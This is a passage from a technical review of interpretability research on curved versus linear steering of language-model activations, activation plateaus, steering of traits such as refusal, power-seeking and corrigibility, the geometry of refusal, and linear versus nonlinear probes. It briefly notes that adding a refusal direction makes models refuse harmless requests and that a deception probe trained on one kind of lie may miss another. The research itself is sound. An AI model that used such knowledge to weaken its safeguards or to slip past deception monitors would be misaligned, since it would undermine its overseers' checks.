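| Final probability of target, learned path | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| In-between answers visited, labelled curve | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| In-between answers visited, learned path | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The learned path gave much more natural answers for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. For ages, it reached the target most decisively but skipped most of the ages in between, so it did not recover the order that makes the concept a curve.

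The first two rows matter more for comparing straight and curved steering. In these rows, both methods changed only the 64 main dimensions, and the labelled curve lost its advantage. But neither method steered the model strongly toward the target, so this result doesn't show that the curve never helped. The target ended with at most 14% of the probability, and for weekdays the most likely token was a day at only about 5% of the points on either path. Wurgaft and colleagues had obtained clear answers from what should be the same intervention along the curve, and it is not known why Oozeer and colleagues did not.

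The learned path's success has a similar problem, because part of it came from replacing the whole activation, as Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge. They also computed the path for weekdays from the exact derivatives of the last layers, which took about three minutes per pair instead of 30 seconds. The result differed from the encoder's path by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this to confirm that the encoder learned the right geometry, but the two paths would also agree if both searches had stayed near the same starting line. Testing a straight line that replaces the whole activation would settle this, but they leave that control to future work.

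### Activation plateaus

Gupta and colleagues tested how strongly the rest of the network reacts at each point on the circle. Their test relies on activation plateaus, regions where changing an activation has little effect on the output.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations of two prompts after the first layer and measured how far the output moved. When they gradually shifted the blend in Qwen2-0.5B from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "was in", the output stayed almost constant, changed abruptly and then settled on a second plateau. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed nearly in proportion to the blend. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training,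 and models with random weights showed almost none, so the plateaus are learned. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the jump in GPT-2 Large gets sharper with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. To see how layers could build up a jump, suppose each layer takes a blend that is a fraction x of the way from one prompt to another and moves it to 3x² − 2x³. A blend that starts a quarter of the way along is at 16% after one layer, 7% after two and 1% after three. At the midpoint, each layer multiplies the slope by 1.5, so after three layers the slope is 3.4 times what it was at the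 start.

The Jacobian measures the steepness at a point. It is the table of slopes of every output number with respect to every input number, and it extends the gradient to outputs that are vectors. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, summarises the table in one number that does not depend on the direction of the change. If the norm is small, small input changes in any direction have little effect on the output.

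The Jacobian norm is a first-order measure, like attribution patching, so its value at a single point gives no information about curvature. Measuring it at many points shows where the slope changes, including bends that a Hessian at the starting point would miss. For example, the logistic function has a slope of 0.018 at −4, 0.25 at 0 and 0.018 at 4, so three measurements are enough to find two plateaus and the jump between them. In GPT-2 Large, the norm peaks where the output jumps. Attribution patching can miss large effects in flat regions such as plateaus.

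Nobody knows for certain why plateaus exist. One theory is that a model with more features than dimensions has to suppress the interference between them, and should therefore react more to real features than to arbitrary directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing activations towards two concepts, such as wealth and gender, and towards mixtures of the two. They modelled the reaction to pushes of size x and y as a function of

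w₁|x|ᵖ + w₂|y|ᵖ

With p = 2 this is a quadratic form, the kind a Hessian gives, and it cannot favour more directions than the activation has dimensions. With a larger p, single concepts have more effect than their mixtures. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.28 for SAE features, but between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control direction. The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.4, an even mixture has to be about 6% larger than a single-concept push to leave the plateau, if we measure each push relative to its own threshold.

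Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could also come from general robustness, or from a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface. Comparisons of sensitivity can also easily mislead. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, an earlier report by Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), found that models react more to changes towards real activations than to random changes, but according to a later note, the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference. Low sensitivity therefore suggests, but does not prove, that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces.

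### Seven dips in sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They averaged the layer 2 activations at the weekday's token for each day, drew a closed curve through the seven averages, and steered along it at constant speed. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response.

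They also computed the Jacobian norm at 56 positions around the circle, at each of 17 distances from its centre. The norm had seven minima, one at each day of the week, and the low values continued outwards past the circle in a pattern the paper compares to spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the network was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
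|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the weekdays' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The effect is large along the circle and modest in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the circle. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the names of the seven days from the output, the pattern became weaker but kept its seven peaks, which suggests the effect does not come only from those names.

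### Looking for something between the days

Despite the staircase, positions between the days could still mean something, most obviously the time of day, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the day before, and phrases for later times shift it towards the day after.

Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with prompts that give a clock time and a day, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. The days are unevenly spaced around the circle. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* also found the weekend separated from the middle of the week in activations, but more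 regular spacing in the model's answers.

In a steering experiment on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day. If position on the weekday circle also encoded the time of day, this should shift the predicted time by up to twelve hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the late-minus-early direction, with its component along the circle removed, shifted the prediction by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other. The model does represent the time of day, and a straight steering vector can change it, but the weekday circle does not encode it.

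Uncertainty between two days is another candidate. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" from complete certainty about one day to an even split. With an even split, activations moved 21% to 27% of the way to the centre along one day's spoke, and did not move round towards the other day. Averaging the activations would have hidden this, because if half are near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean lies in the direction of Tuesday although none of them does. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

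The last test used 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. In units of the circle's radius, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the arcs between days looked occupied. The researchers then replaced the final day of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven distinct clusters. The preceding text mostly shifts all seven days together, without rotating the circle.

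This test is limited because it uses activations at the day token itself. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" cannot reflect a following word such as "night". The activation also starts from one of only seven possible tokens, so finding seven clusters there is less surprising than it would be at a position where the model has to compute a day from earlier tokens.

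### How much of the disagreement remains

The difference in prompts does not explain the conflicting results. Gupta and colleagues first avoided arithmetic questions because these force the model to name a day. Day names get 74% of the probability at the answer position of such questions, and 2% at the end of the sentences Gupta and colleagues used instead. When they repeated the measurements with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 again produced steps. Steering at the answer position in layer 28 produced a smooth response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported.

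The place of the intervention explains most of the difference, though the effect of the layer is hard to separate from that of the token. Steering at the weekday's token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 on. Steering at the answer position did not work until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31, so the two positions can be compared at almost no layer. The layer itself probably matters, because plateaus get sharper when more layers follow the intervention, and only a few follow layer 28. A smooth response at layer 28 may just reflect a smooth change in the scores for the day names, so it is weak evidence that the model has a continuous representation of the week.

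The model also uses the two positions differently: it stores a word it has just read at the weekday's token, and it chooses between possible answers at the answer position, where it can give some probability to each. Even at the answer position, uncertainty does not seem to move activations round the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, questions with larger sums, which leave the model less certain, form a series of separate circles arranged like a curved cylinder. Both studies found that certainty varies mainly across the circle and not along it.

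They also agree that the seven averages lie in calendar order, and Goodfire itself describes seven clusters in a rough circle. Karkada and colleagues showed that the statistics of text can arrange separate words this way in word embeddings, so the circle alone is not evidence of a continuous variable. For weekdays, the evidence favours seven separate states. A sparse autoencoder that gives each day its own direction may therefore describe the model fairly well, even though it breaks up the circle.

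The choice between a straight and a curved path makes little difference when the goal is only to change Monday into Thursday. Both paths have the same endpoints in the dimensions that both change, so adding the difference between the two days' averages is enough. The shape of the path matters when a researcher wants an intermediate amount of something. Ages are a better test of that than weekdays, since the experiment includes 91 of them and the values in between are meaningful, but Gupta and colleagues studied only the weekday circle. It is also unclear whether traits such as refusal or sycophancy have an ordered set of values that a curve could pass through.

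## Steering behavioural traits such as refusal and power-seeking

Traits such as refusal, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) have no obvious order, unlike days or ages. Researchers usually compare texts that show the trait with texts that don't. Steering vectors built from these comparisons work on average but push many individual answers in the wrong direction. Some researchers attribute this to curved representations and have built methods that steer along the curve. A simpler explanation fits the evidence at least as well, namely that traits have straight directions that overlap with other features or differ between prompts.

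### How often steering backfires

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. In one set, the model can take $10 now or $100 in a week, and taking the $10 counts as short-sighted. For each set, they recorded the layer 13 activations for both answers to 250 questions and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. They then added the vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much the logit of the trait-matching answer rose relative to that of the other answer.

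The average change was positive, but the vector made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets, so for some traits steering lowered the likelihood of the intended answer as often as it raised it. On the six sets where steering worked best, the average rise was between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on how the training prompts were written, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by roughly 8 to 23. Even on these sets, the intended answer became less likely for 10% to 23% of the questions.

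One known cause of unreliable steering is that models prefer certain answer words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues in which models favoured "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B", even with balanced training questions. Suppose a vector raises the trait by 1 unit and the word "Yes" by 1.5. It raises the intended answer by 2.5 when that answer is "Yes" and lowers it by 0.5 when it is "No". The average effect is +1, although half the answers move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues also found that the same traits tended to be hard to steer in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

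More elaborate training prompts didn't help. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions to show the trait and some with worked examples, and none was consistently best. Different kinds produced vectors for the same trait with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular, yet all seven kinds tended to succeed and fail on the same traits. Braun and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on how the model represents the trait rather than on the prompts' wording. The result also suggests that several quite different directions can change the same trait.

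### Two warning signs in the training data

Braun found that two measurements of the training activations predict how well a vector will work. The first is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. The second is separability along the vector. If we project every training activation onto the steering direction, separability is

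d′ = |mean with trait − mean without| / √(½(variance with trait + variance without))

If the two group means are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and a lot of overlap. Across the 36 sets, both measurements had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of answers that moved the wrong way.

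Individual differences agreed only modestly with the steering vector, even for the most steerable traits. They were about twice as long as the vector on the most steerable sets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. If all the differences in a set have the same length, which is roughly true here, their average cosine with the steering vector is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable sets and under 0.25 for the least. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so even in the most steerable sets, the difference for a typical training pair points well away from the vector meant to summarise it.

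Activation differences that point in different directions also partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. Braun added each vector at its original length, so vectors with low agreement changed the activations less, and this must account for part of the correlation between agreement and effect size. The correlation between agreement and how often steering shifted answers in the wrong direction is better evidence, since shortening a vector mainly changes the size of its effect and not the sign.

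*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Manifold capacity is higher when a flat boundary needs fewer random dimensions to separate the groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the training differences vary along. The table shows rank correlations with steerability, the slope of the logit difference as steering strength increases.

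| Measurement | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Agreement | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The first two measurements are useful and take little computation, although the vector's length probably inflates these correlations too. The weak result for intrinsic dimension doesn't count against curvature, because a curved line has one dimension, as a straight line does. The predictors may not work everywhere. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bas and Novak as evidence that separability does not consistently predict steering outcomes.

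Low agreement and poor separability do not imply that the model represents a trait nonlinearly, though Braun takes them as signs that it does. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by adding up straight feature directions, so the encoding was linear by construction. In these data, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. A low ratio can therefore simply mean that other features have contaminated the estimate of a straight direction.

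Another of Braun's results is equally inconclusive, though it seems to favour linear encoding. Linear classifiers separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for traits that steered badly. But Braun trained each classifier on only 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and measured the separation on those same activations. With so few points in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the points under almost any labelling, including a random one. Testing the classifiers on new questions would show whether the traits are linearly readable.

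### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a method that bends the steering path without needing labels for intermediate values. It uses kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which finds the main dimensions of variation after adding products of the coordinates. For an activation (x, y), a polynomial of degree 2 adds x², y² and xy. On a circle around the origin, x² + y² is constant, so the circle lies in a flat slice of this larger space. The kernel

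k(a₁, a₂) = (a₁ · a₂ + c)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

gives the dot products in the larger space without listing all the products of coordinates. The method has five steps:

1. Record activations for texts with and without the trait, and use kernel PCA to turn each activation a into 20 numbers, φ(a).
2. Average these numbers for each group and find the direction u from one average to the other, scaled to length 1.
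3. While the model is writing, convert its current activation to φ(a) and add αu.
4. Convert the result back into an activation. There is no exact way to do this, so an approximate inverse ψ estimates the answer from the training activations.
5. Add back the part of the original activation that the conversion lost.

As a formula,

a′ = ψ(φ(a) + αu) + (a − ψ(φ(a)))

This is the curved-steering formula from the previous section, with ψ in place of the fitted curve. When p = 1, it becomes linear steering within the 20 main dimensions.

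Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with ordinary difference-of-means steering in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the trait-matching answer to multiple-choice questions. The last four rows give the rise in the 0–100 score another language model gave to open-ended answers. "Self-awareness" means correctly answering as an AI system, for example when a user asks what the model had for breakfast.

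| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

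Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On the open-ended answers, linear steering did better in four, Curveball in three, and they tied in one. So the claim that Curveball "consistently outperforms" linear steering holds only for the multiple-choice results.

The linear results on Phi also look suspiciously weak. Linear steering moved each of the four multiple-choice traits by less than 3 points, yet it raised the open-ended scores in the same model by 61 to 90. A poor choice of layer or steering strength could explain this just as well as curvature. The comparison also uses each method's largest effect without controlling for side effects such as damage to fluency.

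### Why bending the path might help

Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to Curveball's ability to move different activations in different directions and by different amounts, which a fixed steering vector cannot do. In Llama, the rank correlation between the size of Curveball's step and the distance an activation had to travel was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where Curveball did worse than linear steering, and between 0 and 0.14 for the four tones.

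They also divided the activations without the trait into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one, which they take to mean that different regions need different directions. But clustering can produce such differences even when the trait has a single direction. Suppose that direction is (2, 0), and random variation puts half the activations without the trait at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1), while their partners with the trait average (2, 0) in both cases. The clusters then get the vectors (2, −1) and (2, 1). Variation that both members of a pair share would cancel, so the more of it they share, the smaller this problem is.

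To study curvature without the complications of a real model, Raval and colleagues placed two groups of synthetic points on patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, where κ is the curvature. Linear steering and Curveball performed similarly up to a curvature of about 2. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the sphere, while Curveball remained stable. Above 10, Curveball's points were about three times closer to the data than linear steering's. Curveball also got at least as close to the target group as linear steering did in 72.9% of combinations of curvature and steering strength.

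The design favours Curveball in two ways. The sphere shrinks as the curvature increases, but the range of steering strengths stays the same, so a step of a given length covers ten times as much of the sphere at a curvature of 20 as at 2. Linear steering may break down mainly because it overshoots. Curveball can't overshoot in the same way, because in this test ψ returns a weighted average of the training points, however large α is. A fairer test would scale every step to the distance between the two groups. The threshold of 8 can't be applied directly to language models, since nobody has measured the curvature of real activations on the same scale.

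### Whether the distortion ratio measures curvature

Raval and colleagues also claim to reject linearity directly, using a distortion ratio. They trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code and then decode it again. For 500 random pairs of activations per trait, they computed

distortion = (length of the shortest path between two codes, measured with the decoders) / (straight-line distance between the codes)

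The ratios were often far above 1 and differed between traits such as corrigibility and power-seeking. The researchers conclude that the activations don't have a flat geometry.

However, the two lengths are in different units. The numerator measures how far the decoded activation moves, and the denominator measures how far the code moves. If the decoder multiplied every code by 3, the decoded activations would form a flat space, but every path would be three times as long as the distance between its codes, so the ratio would be 3 everywhere. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution whatever the size of the activations, so there is no reason to expect a ratio of 1 for flat data. Traits could also differ in their ratios just because their activations are more or less spread out.

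The ratio also rises where the decoders disagree. For a single coordinate, a decoder with slope s multiplies short distances by s. The method averages the squared slopes over all decoders and takes the square root. If one decoder has a slope of 1 and another a slope of 3, their average has a slope of 2, but the method multiplies distances by √5, or about 2.24. Decoders tend to disagree where there is little training data, so an empty gap between two clusters can lengthen a path even if all the activations lie in a plane. This helps keep paths close to the data, but it means the ratio, which is supposed to measure shape, also depends on uncertainty about the decoder.

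The ratio rose with curvature in the synthetic data, but in language models it doesn't separate distortion caused by curvature from distortion caused by scale or uncertainty. Dividing the path length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations would fix the units, and a flat surface would then give 1. Even opposite points on a circle would give only π/2, or about 1.57, so ratios far above 1 would require a very winding surface.

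Even a reliable measurement of curvature would not be enough to explain why steering fails. Activations can lie on a curved surface while a trait still has a straight direction, just as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a curve but is something a linear probe can predict accurately. Curvature can explain the failures only if it affects how the model responds when a researcher adds the steering vector.

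### Straight directions that overlap

Gao and colleagues explain the steering failures without curvature. In their cylindrical representation hypothesis, each concept is still a straight direction, but the directions can overlap, as they must when a model has more concepts than dimensions. For a given text, the ideal change is the difference between its activation and that of a similar text that expresses the target concept. This difference is the cylinder's axis. A steering vector computed from many other texts usually points partly along the axis and partly sideways. The sideways part brings in other concepts, which can help or hinder the target concept.

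We can't tell from the direction of the ideal change which concepts it contains. In the crowded toy network from the first section, a cat adds (2, 0), a dog (0, 2) and a horse (1, 1), so a difference of (2, 2) could be a cat and a dog or two units of horse. Gao and colleagues prove that we can use a steering vector and the axis to calculate the size of the vector's sideways part, but not to tell reliably whether that part will help or hinder.

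They call this uncertainty intrinsic, which is too strong. The output depends only on the activations that the later layers receive, so a steering vector has the same effect on two texts with identical activations, whatever mixture of concepts we attribute to them. The theorem limits what a researcher can predict from the two vectors alone, but a researcher who has the full activation can compute the effect by running the remaining layers.

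Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. As they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the target concept needed a greater steering strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at greater strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking the sideways part also shortens the whole vector, which would weaken its effect in any case. For example, if the vector is 60 degrees from the axis, removing the sideways part halves its length.

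In another test, texts with similar ideal changes didn't tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034), as the cylindrical hypothesis predicts. But a curved representation or noise in judging when a concept first appears could produce the same result. The cylindrical hypothesis shows that linear encoding is compatible with erratic steering, but these tests don't rule out curvature.

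Overlap can also make steering easier. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to add a single SAE feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, both at layer 20, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

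Khan and colleagues suggest that adding one feature partly activates its neighbours. If a feature has four neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, and all five promote refusal equally, adding one unit of the feature has the effect of three. Neighbours that represent something else would cause side effects, which the study didn't measure. Crowding predicted the order of the features but not the strength each one needed, and the correlation disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. The keyword test also caught only 57.5% of refusals. Still, the result shows that a steering vector's effect can depend on nearby directions, even if all of them are straight.

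### Length, rotation and combined traits

A steering vector also changes the length of an activation, which the normalisation steps in later layers then rescale. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the trait's direction. If we add 10 units along that direction and normalise the result to length 1, its component along the direction is 10/√200, or about 0.71. Doubling the addition to 20 units raises the component to only 0.89, an increase of about a quarter. If the original activation has length 20, adding 10 units gives a component of just 0.45. The same vector can therefore have different effects on two prompts, even though the trait has one straight direction.

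Angular Steering, a 2025 method by Vu and Nguyen, avoids changing the length of activations by rotating them within a fixed plane. The rotation follows an arc, but the plane is a linear subspace, so better results from rotation wouldn't show that the model stores the trait along a curve. It is also unclear how much of the unreliability of steering comes from changes in length. Braun found that the differences between training pairs varied in length by similar proportions for steerable and unsteerable traits, and attributes the unreliability to inconsistent direction instead. However, Braun measured the lengths of these differences, whereas normalisation depends on the length of the whole activation.

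When steering towards several traits at once, the best way to add one trait may depend on the others. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues introduced K-Steering in 2025, which trains a nonlinear classifier to recognise several traits in activations and steers along the gradient of its scores. If the classifier were linear, with score w · a for an activation a, the gradient would be w everywhere and the method would reduce to adding a fixed steering vector. With a nonlinear score, the direction can change with the activation. For example, if the score is x × y for an activation (x, y), the gradient is (1, 2) at the point (2, 1) and (2, 1) at the point (1, 2).

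This flexibility can help with interactions, which fixed vectors ignore. But it doesn't show how the model encodes the traits, since crowding alone can give a nonlinear classifier an advantage. The same ambiguity applies to Curveball. Both methods adapt to the current activation. Comparing them with a small set of fixed vectors, one for each type of prompt, would show whether they need curves.

### The geometry of refusal

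Researchers have studied the geometry of refusal more closely than that of most traits. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that harmful and harmless requests differ along one direction in activation space, which would make refusal about as linear as a trait can be. Moving an activation towards the harmful side makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

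Later that year, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that the refusal direction also needs a reference point. An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant. If harmless requests average 3 along the direction and harmful ones average 7, zero has no special meaning, just as 0°C doesn't mean an absence of heat. The constant matters for measuring refusal, but it doesn't make the function curved, and linear probes already include one.

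In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that one direction isn't enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes cones of up to five dimensions, in which every direction affects refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c₅r₅, with no negative coefficients

where r₁ to r₅ are directions. This could explain how researchers can obtain quite different steering vectors for the same trait, as Braun and colleagues did with different prompts.

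The cone shows that refusal has more than one direction, but it is still made of directions. The sum of any two vectors in the cone is also in the cone, as is every point on the straight line between them. The weekday circle lacks this property, since the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies well inside the circle rather than on it. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can influence each other's effects, because later layers process them together. In the terms of the first section, this is a failure of linear response, not of linear encoding.

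The possible counterexample mentioned earlier, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reports that a learned nonlinear feature controls refusal more precisely than linear features do. This would show that the model itself stores refusal nonlinearly only if the feature also outperformed a cone of directions, not just a single direction, on kinds of requests that neither was fitted to.

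## What nonlinear probes find that linear probes miss

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum of a linear probe with a small neural network, usually an MLP with one hidden layer. If it reads a concept much more accurately than a linear probe does, the model may encode the concept nonlinearly, but the gap can also come from crowding, from the researcher choosing the wrong labels, or from the probe doing the computation itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both kinds of probe on the same activations to infer whether the encoding is nonlinear. Concept erasure, which removes a concept from the activations and then checks whether a probe can still find it, is a stricter test, but its results are also easy to misread.

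### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known case of misleading labels comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

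Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, compared with 27% to 29% on a copy of the network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, but about 26% on the random copy. The comparison with random weights, which catches many false findings, therefore seemed to support a nonlinear encoding of the board.

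The linear probes had learned very little about colour. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right on 53% of squares plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly at three of the eight depths tested.

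| Probe and labels | First | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%, and its linear probe worked even on a one-layer network.

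The two sets of labels differ only by whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Then

colour = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. The rules for legal moves depend on which discs are mine and which are yours, so the network has no obvious need for the colour. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, and a linear probe cannot. Li and colleagues were right that the colour is readable only nonlinearly, but the multiplication was probably the probe's own work.

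Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses m by flipping single discs. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors with the activations unchanged, and adding the direction reduced this to 0.10. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations by gradient descent on the nonlinear probe, left 0.12. For emptying a square, the linear method left 0.02 errors and the nonlinear method 0.11. The nonlinear probe therefore gave no better control over the network, even though it read colour far better than a linear probe did.

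Relabelling also needs limits, because if we can rename features freely, no encoding will ever count as nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The new labels in Othello are convincing because they follow from the rules of the game and adding their directions to the model's activations changes its moves as predicted.

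### Two linear features and their exclusive-or

The colour of an Othello disc is an exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where x is 1 if a sentence begins with "Alice" and y is 1 if it contains "not". Both are 0 otherwise. Then

exclusive-or = x + y − 2xy

Suppose x and y are each 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. No linear probe can tell from x and y whether exactly one of the two conditions holds. For any weights, the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so (1, 0) and (0, 1) can't both be above the threshold while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both below it. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by checking whether at least one condition holds.

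A nonlinear probe can compute the exclusive-or of two binary features x and y with only two ReLU neurons, as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). Its perfect score shows that the activation contains both features, but not that the model combined them. A linear probe's success would be more informative, because a linear probe can compute the exclusive-or only if something before it has already combined the features. For example, if the activation also contained z = xy, a linear probe could compute the exclusive-or with weights (1, 1, −2) on (x, y, z).

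Language models seem to compute the exclusive-or of features even when the combination looks useless. In the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks reported that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read these exclusive-ors. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model and got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on the exclusive-or.

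Another commenter suggested that the combination is a by-product of interference. If the same attention head helps write both features, each feature's representation changes slightly when the other is present. Suppose "Alice" adds (1, 0, 0) and "not" adds (0, 1, 0), but together they produce (1, 1, 0.1). A linear probe with weights (1, 1, −20) then computes the exclusive-or exactly, even though the model does not use it.

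A probe needs large weights to read a small trace like this. In a toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), the largest weight was 13.3 for reading an exclusive-or and 4 for reading one of its inputs. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it will tend to produce a probe that reads the input instead. This matters when the training texts are too uniform. If none of them contains "not", then "Alice" and the exclusive-or have the same value on every training text, but they have opposite values on any text that does contain "not". A deception probe trained on one kind of lie could fail on another for the same reason.

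### Checking what the probe did itself

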